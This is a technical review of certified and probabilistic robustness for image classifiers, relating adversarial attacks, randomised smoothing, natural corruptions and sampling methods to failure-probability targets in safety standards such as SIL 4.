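*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and *randomised smoothing* as the two leading approaches for $\ell_2$ balls. Smoothing works with any classifier $f$. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. This majority vote is called the *smoothed* classifier.

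Suppose $f$ gives the correct label on a proportion $p$ of all noisy copies of $x$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies around the new image still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the proportion cannot fall very far. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that it stays at or above

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct label keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, that is, for every $d$ below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the safe radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

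The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply to a system that runs $f$ without the noise. Engineers estimate a lower limit for $p$ from a sample of noisy copies because they cannot calculate it exactly. Huang and colleagues call this kind of result a statistical guarantee, as opposed to the yes-or-no answer of an exact verifier. A common setting allows a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, which is ten times the failure probability that SIL 4 permits per demand. More samples can reduce the chance of a wrong certificate.

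### From proofs to a failure probability

All these methods deal with one image at a time. To get a probability, draw an image $x$ from the operational profile and add a random disturbance, such as sensor noise. Then define four quantities, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- $F = 1$ if the classifier mislabels the disturbed image.
- $W = 1$ if it mislabels any image in the ball around $x$, including $x$ itself.
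- $C = 1$ if somebody has proved that it labels the whole ball correctly.
- $A = 1$ if an attack has found a mislabelled image in the ball.

If the disturbance never leaves the ball, a failure means that the ball contains a mislabelled image, so $F \leq W$. A ball with a mislabelled image cannot have a valid proof, so $W \leq 1 - C$. Averaging over the operational profile gives

$$P(F = 1) \;\leq\; P(W = 1) \;\leq\; 1 - P(C = 1).$$

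The failure probability is at most the true worst-case error, which is at most one minus the certified accuracy. If every wrong label counts as a failure, this failure probability is the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

If the disturbance leaves the ball with probability $q$, the worst assumption is that the classifier then always fails:

$$P(F = 1) \;\leq\; 1 - P(C = 1) + q.$$

This extra term is easy to underestimate. If the ball allows each colour value to change by 2 steps out of 255, and the noise has a standard deviation of half a step, a single value leaves the allowed range only about once in 16,000 times. But a thumbnail has 3,072 values, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 18%. To bring $q$ below 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation would have to shrink to about 0.36 steps. Snow or a dirty lens changes many values a great deal, so $q$ is close to 1 and the inequality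 is useless.

An attack establishes only that its success rate is at most the worst-case error, $P(A = 1) \leq P(W = 1)$. The failure probability is also at most the worst-case error, so the attack's success rate could be higher or lower than the failure probability. If an attack fails on every image, $P(A = 1)$ is zero, but the failure probability could still have any value.

The network that Melis and colleagues trained with their mixture labels 79.21% of unaltered test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnails in ten classes. With changes of up to 2 steps, it withstands AutoAttack on 68.39% of the images and has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, so its true worst-case error is between 31.61% and 34.92%. Its failure probability under random disturbances inside the ball can't exceed the worst-case error, so it is at most about 35%. SIL 4 allows at most 0.01% per demand, which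 makes the bound about 3,500 times too high.

The network's true failure rate could be far lower than 35%, and the proofs cannot show how much lower. Still, 20.79 of the 34.92 percentage points come from unaltered images that the network mislabels, which a better verifier could not remove. The other 14.13 points come from images that it labels correctly but for which no proof exists.

### The best certified and attacked accuracies

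*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the AutoAttack results of 186 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, whose newest entry dated from 2024. The table lists the best of these results alongside leading certified accuracies. ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The $\ell_\infty$ changes are in 255ths of the full brightness range, except for MNIST, where the limit is a tenth of that range. The $\ell_2$ distances use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

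| Dataset and ball | Evidence | Correct when unaltered | Attacked or certified accuracy | Worst-case error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8 steps | Attack | 93.6% | 75.28% | at least 24.7% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Attack | 95.51% | 87.28% | at least 12.7% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4 steps | Attack | 78.80% | 62.12% | at least 37.9% | Bunzel |
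| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | Proof | 99.25% | 98.53% | at most 1.5% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2 steps | Proof | 79.21% | 65.08% | at most 34.9% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8 steps | Proof | 54.84% | 40.39% | at most 59.6% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% | at most 18.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% | at most 58.8% | Hu and colleagues |
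| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% | at most 77.6% | Hu and colleagues |

The 40.39% belongs to SortNet, an older Lipschitz network that Melis and colleagues used for comparison. Their own method reached 35.84% in that ball.

The same calculation with the proofs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 147 times the SIL 4 ceiling for handwritten digits, 1,830 times for the best CIFAR-10 result and 5,880 times for ImageNet in the smaller ball. The attack rows give no such bound. For CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, the best attacked accuracy is 75.28% and the best certified accuracy is 40.39%, but they come from different networks. Nobody knows whether the first network's true worst-case accuracy is close to 75% or well below it.

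Better proofs alone would not close the gap, because networks also mislabel unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, with no training for robustness, is 99.50% accurate, so it mislabels one unaltered image in 200, which is fifty times the SIL 4 ceiling. The most robust network at 8 steps mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, almost thirteen times as many. Part of this difference is due to the networks' designs. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks of the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the ball.

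The certified figures are probably somewhat inflated too. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly adjust their training settings on the same test images they later use for scoring. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to adjust the settings, every method did worse. Adjusting on the test images doesn't invalidate the proof for any of them, but it makes the share of proved images too high an estimate of the share among new images, which the inequality requires. They also found only marginal progress at 8 steps since the introduction of IBP training.

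A safety argument also needs test images from the operational profile, and CIFAR-10's small images of subjects such as frogs and ships do not represent what a car will encounter. A test set of 10,000 images is also too small. If one image in 10,000 were impossible to certify, a test set of that size would contain no such images 37% of the time.

Finally, a proof covers only changes within a specified ball. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 70.6% for its network BRONet on CIFAR-10, in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 36/255. Under attacks that could change every value by up to 8 steps of 1/255, the same network's accuracy was only 21.0%. Accuracy drops because these attacks can move an image far outside the ball. Changing all 3,072 values by the same amount moves the image $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$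 times that amount in straight-line distance, so the certificate covers a uniform change of only about 0.65 steps. Before using the certificate, an engineer therefore needs to compare the ball with the disturbances that the camera will produce.

### Adversarial noise as an upper bound

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, proposed using adversarial attacks to check whether a network's failure rate is low enough, because certifying a very low rate by ordinary testing takes an impractical number of images. They also wanted a test that developers could repeat after every software change. They argued that dust, lens flare, rain or a failing sensor could produce harmful noise by accident. An attack simulates the worst such noise, so the failure rate under attack should be an upper bound on the failure rate in use. A developer would run several attacks over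 a range of settings and reject any network whose failure rate under attack exceeded the limit in the safety standard.

They tried this on a ResNet, a common type of image network, with CIFAR-10, and on a simpler network with MNIST. They combined eight attacks with a range of defences, such as adding noise to the training images, reducing the precision of the input, and hiding low-confidence answers. Each attack ran on 100 images and was limited to just ten iterations. They measured performance on unaltered images using all 10,000 test images. They defined the failure rate as the number of wrong labels per second of computing time.

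They put the true failure rate between $10^{-4}$ per second, from the unaltered images, and a worst case of about $10^{-1}$ per second for MNIST and $10^{2}$ for CIFAR-10. They cited a limit of $10^{-9}$ per second for life-threatening situations. No defence worked against all the attacks, and the attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label succeeded on 80% of images with changes of at most one byte. They concluded that every configuration they tested fell far short of the safety standards.

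Meyers and colleagues measure the failure rate against computing time, which is a problem because computing time depends on the processor. They acknowledge that faster hardware would raise the rate because the network would make its mistakes sooner. A defence that only slows the network down therefore makes it look safer, and they found that most of the improvement from defences came from the extra time, not from better accuracy. In a car, the relevant rate is how often the camera delivers an image. Their table of safety levels also gives limits per second for on-demand functions, although IEC 61508 states those limits per demand.

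The lower figure of $10^{-4}$ is also doubtful. They derive it roughly from accuracies of 99.96% on MNIST and 99.83% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy measures errors per image, not per second. The CIFAR-10 accuracy may also be a mistake, because it is higher than the 99.50% that Bunzel lists as the best of any network.

A deeper flaw in the proposed upper bound is that the attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. An upper bound on failures in use must be at least as high as the true worst-case error, or have some other proven relation to the failure probability. Meyers and colleagues concede that their attacks are not optimal and therefore underestimate failure, and argue that this strengthens their conclusion. It does strengthen the claim that the worst case is bad, but a bad worst case does not show that accidental failures are frequent. A network that passed their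 test could still fail more often in use than under attack.

The bound would hold only if the attack found a mislabelled image in every ball that contains one, which only an exact verifier can guarantee. The natural disturbances would also have to stay inside the ball, or the engineer would have to add the probability $q$ that they leave it. The test images would have to come from the operational profile, and the engineer would have to express the result as a probability per image and multiply it by the number of images per hour. With those changes, the method becomes the calculation from certified accuracy.

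Even without attacks, these networks would fall far short of SIL 1 if every mislabeled image counted as a dangerous failure. At the ten images a second in Lohn's example, a network with a true accuracy of 99.96% would mislabel about 14 images an hour, more than a million times the failure rate SIL 1 allows.

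## Why can a network that is easy to attack rarely fail by chance?

A small change to an image usually fools a network only if it pushes thousands of pixel values in the right directions at once. An attacker can calculate those directions, but random noise almost never matches them. A network can therefore make very few mistakes on noisy images even if nearly every image has an adversarial example close to it. This argument assumes that the noise changes each pixel independently, so it does not apply to fog, glare or wear.

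### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

Take a classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the label. Suppose an image has a total of 10, which is its margin, and each input can change by at most 0.01.

The attacker subtracts 0.01 from every input whose weight is +1 and adds 0.01 to all the others. Each change lowers the total by 0.01, so together they lower it by 100, from 10 to −90, and the label flips. Changes of just over 0.001 per input would have been enough.

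Now let each input change at random instead, independently and uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01. Most of the changes cancel out, and the total moves with a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \frac{0.01^2}{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

A flip needs a fall of 10, which is more than 17 standard deviations. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general bound on sums of independent random quantities with limited ranges, puts the chance of such a fall at no more than

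$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2 \times 10^2}{10{,}000 \times 0.02^2}\right) = e^{-50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22},$$

where 0.02 is the width of each input's range. At a thousand random trials a second, the first flip would take on average more than ten times the age of the universe.

The worst change in the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the typical random change grows only with its square root. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the proportional growth to explain why attacks work. They also found that random noise is a poor substitute for attacks in training. Their fast gradient sign method fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of handwritten digits. Training on attacked images cut this to 17.9%, while training on two kinds of random noise of the same size gave rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

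The margin matters as much as the number of inputs. If the image had a margin of 0.5 instead of 10, the same random changes would flip its label about 19% of the time. If only one image in a thousand had such a small margin, those few images would cause nearly all the failures, and the failure rate over all images would be about 0.0002.

### Random noise on real networks

The comparison between random and worst-case changes requires only a nearly flat boundary between the two labels near the image, not a linear network. Real networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) even found that a network's output bends more often along the direction of an attack than along a random one, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

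Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary curves little enough, a change in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change to flip the label, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. They also considered an attacker who can only combine $m$ randomly chosen patterns, and predicted that this attacker needs a change $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. If $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the change must be only ten times as long. On four networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction, even with $m$ this small.

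Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise. For each image they looked for the smallest adversarial change, then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. The last three columns give the share of attackable images for which at least one random change altered the classification.

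| Test images | Attackable | Flipped at 2 times | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (ResNet50) | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

The ImageNet result is striking, since random changes ten times as long as a successful attack left 97.5% of the attackable images with the right label in every trial. The traffic signs did less well, and worse than the theory allows. Sutton and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an image with $n$ inputs, a random change drawn from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses it with probability at most

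$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

A traffic-sign image in this experiment has 2,700 inputs. For random perturbations ten times as long as the attack, the formula gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the decision boundary, so 2,000 tries per image should flip at most 0.13% of the images. In the experiment, 36.1% flipped. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack missed closer errors. An engineer therefore can't trust a failure rate calculated with this formula from the length of a successful attack.

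### From an error rate to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, using the network's error rate in noise to work out how close the nearest error must be.

Suppose the images that the classifier gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the original. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. It exceeds $d$ with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, with $\Phi$ as in randomised smoothing. Solving for the distance gives

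$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% and $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noise vector on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, about 170 times that distance. So a classifier that fails 1% of the time in heavy, visible noise must also fail on some image that looks identical to the original.

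A measurable error rate in noise thus implies close adversarial examples, at least when the boundary is flat, but the converse does not hold, because the rate also depends on how strong the noise is. If the nearest error stays at 0.23 and the noise is halved from $\sigma = 0.1$ to $\sigma = 0.05$, the error rate falls from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. At $\sigma = 0.04$ it is about 3 in a billion. An attack finds the same adversarial example in all three cases. The failure rate is also easy to misjudge, since an engineer who assumed $\sigma = 0.05$ for a camera whose noise was actually 0.1 would underestimate it by a factor of about 6,000.

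Ford and colleagues proved a weaker result for boundaries of any shape. They used the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* to show that if a classifier has an error rate of $\mu$ in noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bound doesn't apply to the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 38.96 of the original photograph and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes an error about 1% of the time, and the typical noisy image is only 0.16 away from an error, but the clean photograph is 38.96 away.

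### How flat are the boundaries?

Ford and colleagues examined whether real networks resemble the flat boundary or the imaginary sphere. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network failed 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

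They also drew slices through the space of images. In one, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made the network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, noise would push 38% of the noisy copies across it. Either the network already misclassified this photograph very often in noise, or that boundary is far from flat.

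A second experiment started from noisy images instead of clean ones and measured the median distance to an error. The results were close to the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther away mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

An adversarially trained classifier for MNIST digits was an exception to this pattern. It resisted small perturbations but was less accurate than an ordinary classifier on noisy images, scoring 78.2% versus 96.9% with Gaussian noise and 27.5% versus 81.4% when the noise blotted out random pixels. Earlier work had found that this classifier in effect rounds each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

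These experiments support the flat-boundary model at error rates around 1%. Safety arguments need rates of one in 10,000 or far lower, where small pockets of errors could matter more than the main boundary. A pocket that causes one failure in 100,000 would be too small to notice in a test with a 1% error rate, but at half the noise it could still cause more failures than the 1.6 in a million that the formula predicts.

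Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence test it on noisy images, because such tests take little compute. These tests would have exposed several published defences that had only masked their gradients, since those defences gave no improvement on images with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues also say that errors on corrupted images already make a system insecure. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2018 about errors on ordinary images.

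### Fog, glare and compression

The linear classifier resisted random changes because the changes were independent and cancelled out. Suppose 6,000 of its weights are +1 and 4,000 are −1, and all the inputs change by the same random amount $c$, as they might when the light changes. The total then moves by $2{,}000c$. If $c$ is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, the label flips whenever $c$ is below −0.005, which happens a quarter of the time. The change in each input has the same range and distribution as before, but the chance of failure has risen from below $2 \times 10^{-22}$ to 25%.

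Many natural disturbances have this shared structure. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) contrasts adversarial changes, which look like meaningless noise, with fog and blur, which alter the whole image in a pattern. Training against one kind can make the other worse. Ford and colleagues tested three of their CIFAR-10 networks on simulated fog and reduced contrast at the highest severity:

| Training | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy at low contrast |
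|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 38.0% | 19.4% |

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) traces this to spatial frequency. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect an image's low frequencies (its broad areas of light and dark). Both kinds of training made networks much more robust to high-frequency changes, which affect fine detail, but less robust to low-frequency ones.

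Even faint disturbances that no attacker chose can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with Gaussian noise, and it correctly labelled 57% of photographs with severe noise of that kind. When the same noisy photographs were also JPEG-compressed, accuracy fell to 10%, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

The size of such a disturbance is a poor guide to whether it changes what an image shows. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip with noise, blur and stronger colours. Each alteration changed some colour value by 240 steps out of 255, and the picture still showed a rose hip. Another change of the same size turned it into a picture of something else. A classifier required to keep its label throughout a perturbation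 ball big enough to include the blurred picture would therefore have to label the other object "rose hip" too. The team proposes measuring how far a change moves the image towards training images of other classes, which accounts for direction as well as size.

Recent papers differ on whether networks that handle corrupted images well also resist attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a series of image networks with a progressively narrower internal layer. Their accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with their ordinary accuracy, while their resistance to attacks was uniformly low. Accuracy on corrupted images was therefore little guide to which of these networks was easier to attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two image-processing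 components it recommends against attacks also coped better with every type of corruption tested. It compared them only with other attack-resistant components, so the result does not show that such components handle corruptions such as fog better than ordinary ones.

*From Snow to Rain* (2026), which tests training methods on traffic signs in snow and rain, notes that networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. Most corruption benchmarks simulate the weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked such simulations against real street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel as a category such as road, car or person. Across networks, average performance under 15 simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in real adverse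 conditions. The correlation was 0.867 for snow alone, but 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for simulated brightness against real night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. The simulation could still give the wrong failure probability, because even if simulated and real failure rates were perfectly correlated, every network could fail twice as often in real fog as in simulated fog.

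## How is robustness measured and trained for as a probability?

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network still gives the right label after a random disturbance to its input. Failures can be too rare to measure by simply repeating the test, so researchers estimate this probability with special sampling methods or calculate a bound on it. Both results depend on which disturbances the researchers assume.

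### From one image to many

Let $\delta$ be a random disturbance with distribution $\omega$, for example independent noise on every colour value. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, probabilistic robustness is

$$\text{PR}(x) = P_{\delta \sim \omega}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big).$$

If 3 noisy copies in 1,000 get a wrong label, $\text{PR}(x)$ is 0.997. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) replaces the true label $y$ with the network's own label $f(x)$. A classifier that labels a Stop sign and all its noisy copies "Speed Limit 45" then gets a $\text{PR}(x)$ of 1, so a safety argument needs the version with the true label.

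Averaging over the operational profile gives a figure for the whole network, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness:

$$\overline{\text{PR}} = \sum_x \mathrm{Op}(x)\, \text{PR}(x).$$

If $\omega$ matches the real disturbances and every wrong label counts as a failure, $1 - \overline{\text{PR}}$ is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose 90% of the signs a car encounters are clean, 9% are faded, and 1% are half hidden, and that under noise the network mislabels clean signs 0% of the time, faded signs 0.1% of the time, and half-hidden signs 30% of the time. The average failure probability is then $0.09 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.00309$, and the half-hidden signs account for 97% of it.

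*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead measures $\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)$, the share of images on which the network fails with a probability of at most $\rho$. In the example, $\text{ProbAcc}(0.01)$ is 99%. It would still be 99% if the network failed on half-hidden signs only 2% of the time, although the average failure probability would fall by more than 90%.

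They also use a measure from finance, *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the disturbances. For a loss $\ell$,

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell) = \min_{\alpha}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \alpha,\, 0)\big]\right).$$

Suppose that of 100 equally likely disturbances to one photograph, 90 give a loss of 0.1, nine give 0.5 and one gives 2. With two labels, the predicted label changes at a loss of 0.69, so only one disturbance causes an error and $\text{PR}(x)$ is 0.99. The average loss is 0.155 and the highest is 2. The worst 5% are one loss of 2 and four of 0.5, so the CVaR is $(2 + 4 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.8$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula also gives $0.5 + (0.01 \times 1.5)/0.05 = 0.8$.

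### Sampling rare failures

The simplest way to estimate $\text{PR}(x)$ is to run the network on many noisy copies of $x$ and count the errors. If the failure probability is $p$, we expect one failure in $1/p$ runs, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about $3/p$ runs. An estimate of $p$ that is typically within 10% of the true value takes about $100/p$ runs, which is 100 million runs for a single photograph if $p$ is one in a million.

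Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $s$ be the margin with its sign reversed, so that the network fails when $s \geq 0$. For a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

$$P(s \geq 0) = P(s \geq L_1) \times P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}).$$

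Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. The algorithm sets the levels as it runs, usually so that a tenth of the current sample passes each one.

For a worked example, suppose that noise lowers the margin of one photograph by a random amount with a standard normal distribution, and that the margin starts at 4.5. The network fails if the drop reaches 4.5. In an ideal run with 10,000 copies:

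1. The algorithm draws 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph. A tenth of them have a drop above 1.28, which becomes the first level.
2. It discards the other 9,000 and duplicates the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. It gives each copy many small random changes, rejecting any that would bring the drop back below 1.28. The duplicates spread out into a new sample of the disturbances beyond that level.
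4. A tenth of the new sample has a drop above 2.33. The algorithm repeats the process and finds further levels at 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26.
5. Of the 10,000 copies beyond 4.26, about 3,400 are also beyond 4.5.

The estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.34 = 3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is the correct value.

The small changes take most of the computation, because the network has to process every changed copy. With the 1,000 changes per copy that Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, each round takes 10 million runs of the network, and this example takes 50 million. Plain sampling with 50 million runs would find about 170 failures, enough for a good estimate. Splitting is more useful when failures are much rarer, because the number of runs it needs grows with the number of levels. At a failure probability of $10^{-12}$, it would need somewhat more than 100 million runs, while plain sampling would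 need a trillion to expect one failure.

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Its designers had specified 500 properties it should satisfy, and exact verification had shown that 172 could fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no failure for eight of these. Splitting found failures for all 172, and typically took 3 seconds where plain sampling took 3 minutes. Neither method reported a failure for the other 328.

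The collision network has only six inputs. On an image network with about two million parameters, one estimate took 5 to 15 minutes for a single image, so 10,000 test images would take at least five weeks on the same hardware. For the image networks, Webb and colleagues could check the estimates only against plain sampling, which works only where failures are fairly common. Splitting also relies on the score rising gradually towards a failure. If the scores don't rise around a small pocket of errors, the algorithm may discard the copies nearest to it in the first round, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures.

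Zhao lists 15 papers with methods for estimating probabilistic robustness or related measures. Nearly all are for image classifiers, and only two deal with changes such as rotation.

### Bounds without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a lower limit on $\text{PR}(x)$ without drawing any samples. They start from an existing method for worst-case proofs, such as CROWN, which finds a linear function that stays below the margin throughout the perturbation ball:

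$$m(x + \delta) \;\geq\; c + \sum_i a_i \delta_i.$$

If each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case proof succeeds when $c > \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. Weng and colleagues instead ask how likely the right-hand side is to be positive when the changes are random. For independent changes that average zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\text{PR}(x) \;\geq\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{c^2}{2\epsilon^2 \sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

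(With several wrong labels, one adds their failure probabilities.) The worst-case method has already computed $c$ and the $a_i$, so almost no extra computation is needed.

For a linear classifier, the bound on the margin is exact. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the worst-case limit is 0.001 per input, but this formula allows random changes 23 times as large with a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. On real networks, Weng and colleagues report that at the same failure probability, the permitted changes were at most 78.9% larger than the worst-case limit for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. The gain over the worst-case limit is smaller than in the linear case because the linear function has to stay below the margin throughout the ball, so the bound loosens as the ball grows.

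Weng and colleagues describe these results as holding with 99.99% confidence. This figure is the probability of a correct label under the assumed noise, and it does not measure how likely the noise assumption is to be right.

### Training against most disturbances

Robey and colleagues argued that adversarial training is too conservative, because a few rare disturbances determine the result. In *probabilistically robust learning*, the network may be wrong on up to a share $\rho$ of the disturbances. Their algorithm draws random noise for each training image, estimates the loss threshold that separates the worst share $\rho$ from the rest, and trains on the losses above it, which amounts to minimising the CVaR.

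They also studied an idealised problem in which the two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions and the classifier is linear. They proved that the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but does not shrink when $\rho$ is exactly zero. So in high dimensions, ignoring even a tiny share of the disturbances can remove nearly all the extra error.

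On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, they measured:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Under random noise, the probabilistically robust network made errors 6.2% of the time and the adversarially trained one 15.9%. Under the attack, the probabilistically robust network got almost no answers right. The ProbAcc figures are less precise than they look, because Robey and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies per image. An image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass the 1% test about 40% of the time.

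### A benchmark and its denominator

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, ten network designs and seven datasets. They concluded that adversarial training usually improves worst-case robustness and also improves probabilistic robustness without targeting it. Models trained specifically for probabilistic robustness were more accurate on unaltered images but had almost no resistance to strong attacks. The researchers suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness.

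That seems to contradict Robey and colleagues' table, but the two papers average over different images. Zhang and colleagues calculate probabilistic robustness only over the test images that a network labels correctly without noise. A network that mislabels many unaltered images can therefore still score close to 100%. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on unaltered images gives approximately the share of all noisy images that the network gets right. (This treats every image that starts out wrong as wrong in noise too.)

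The table applies this to the published results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, with a maximum size of 0.03 (about 8 steps) or 0.12 (about 31 steps). AT-PR is a hybrid method that trains on the attacked image surrounded by the widest region of errors, instead of the attacked image with the highest loss.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Right overall at 0.03 | Right overall at 0.12 |
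|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

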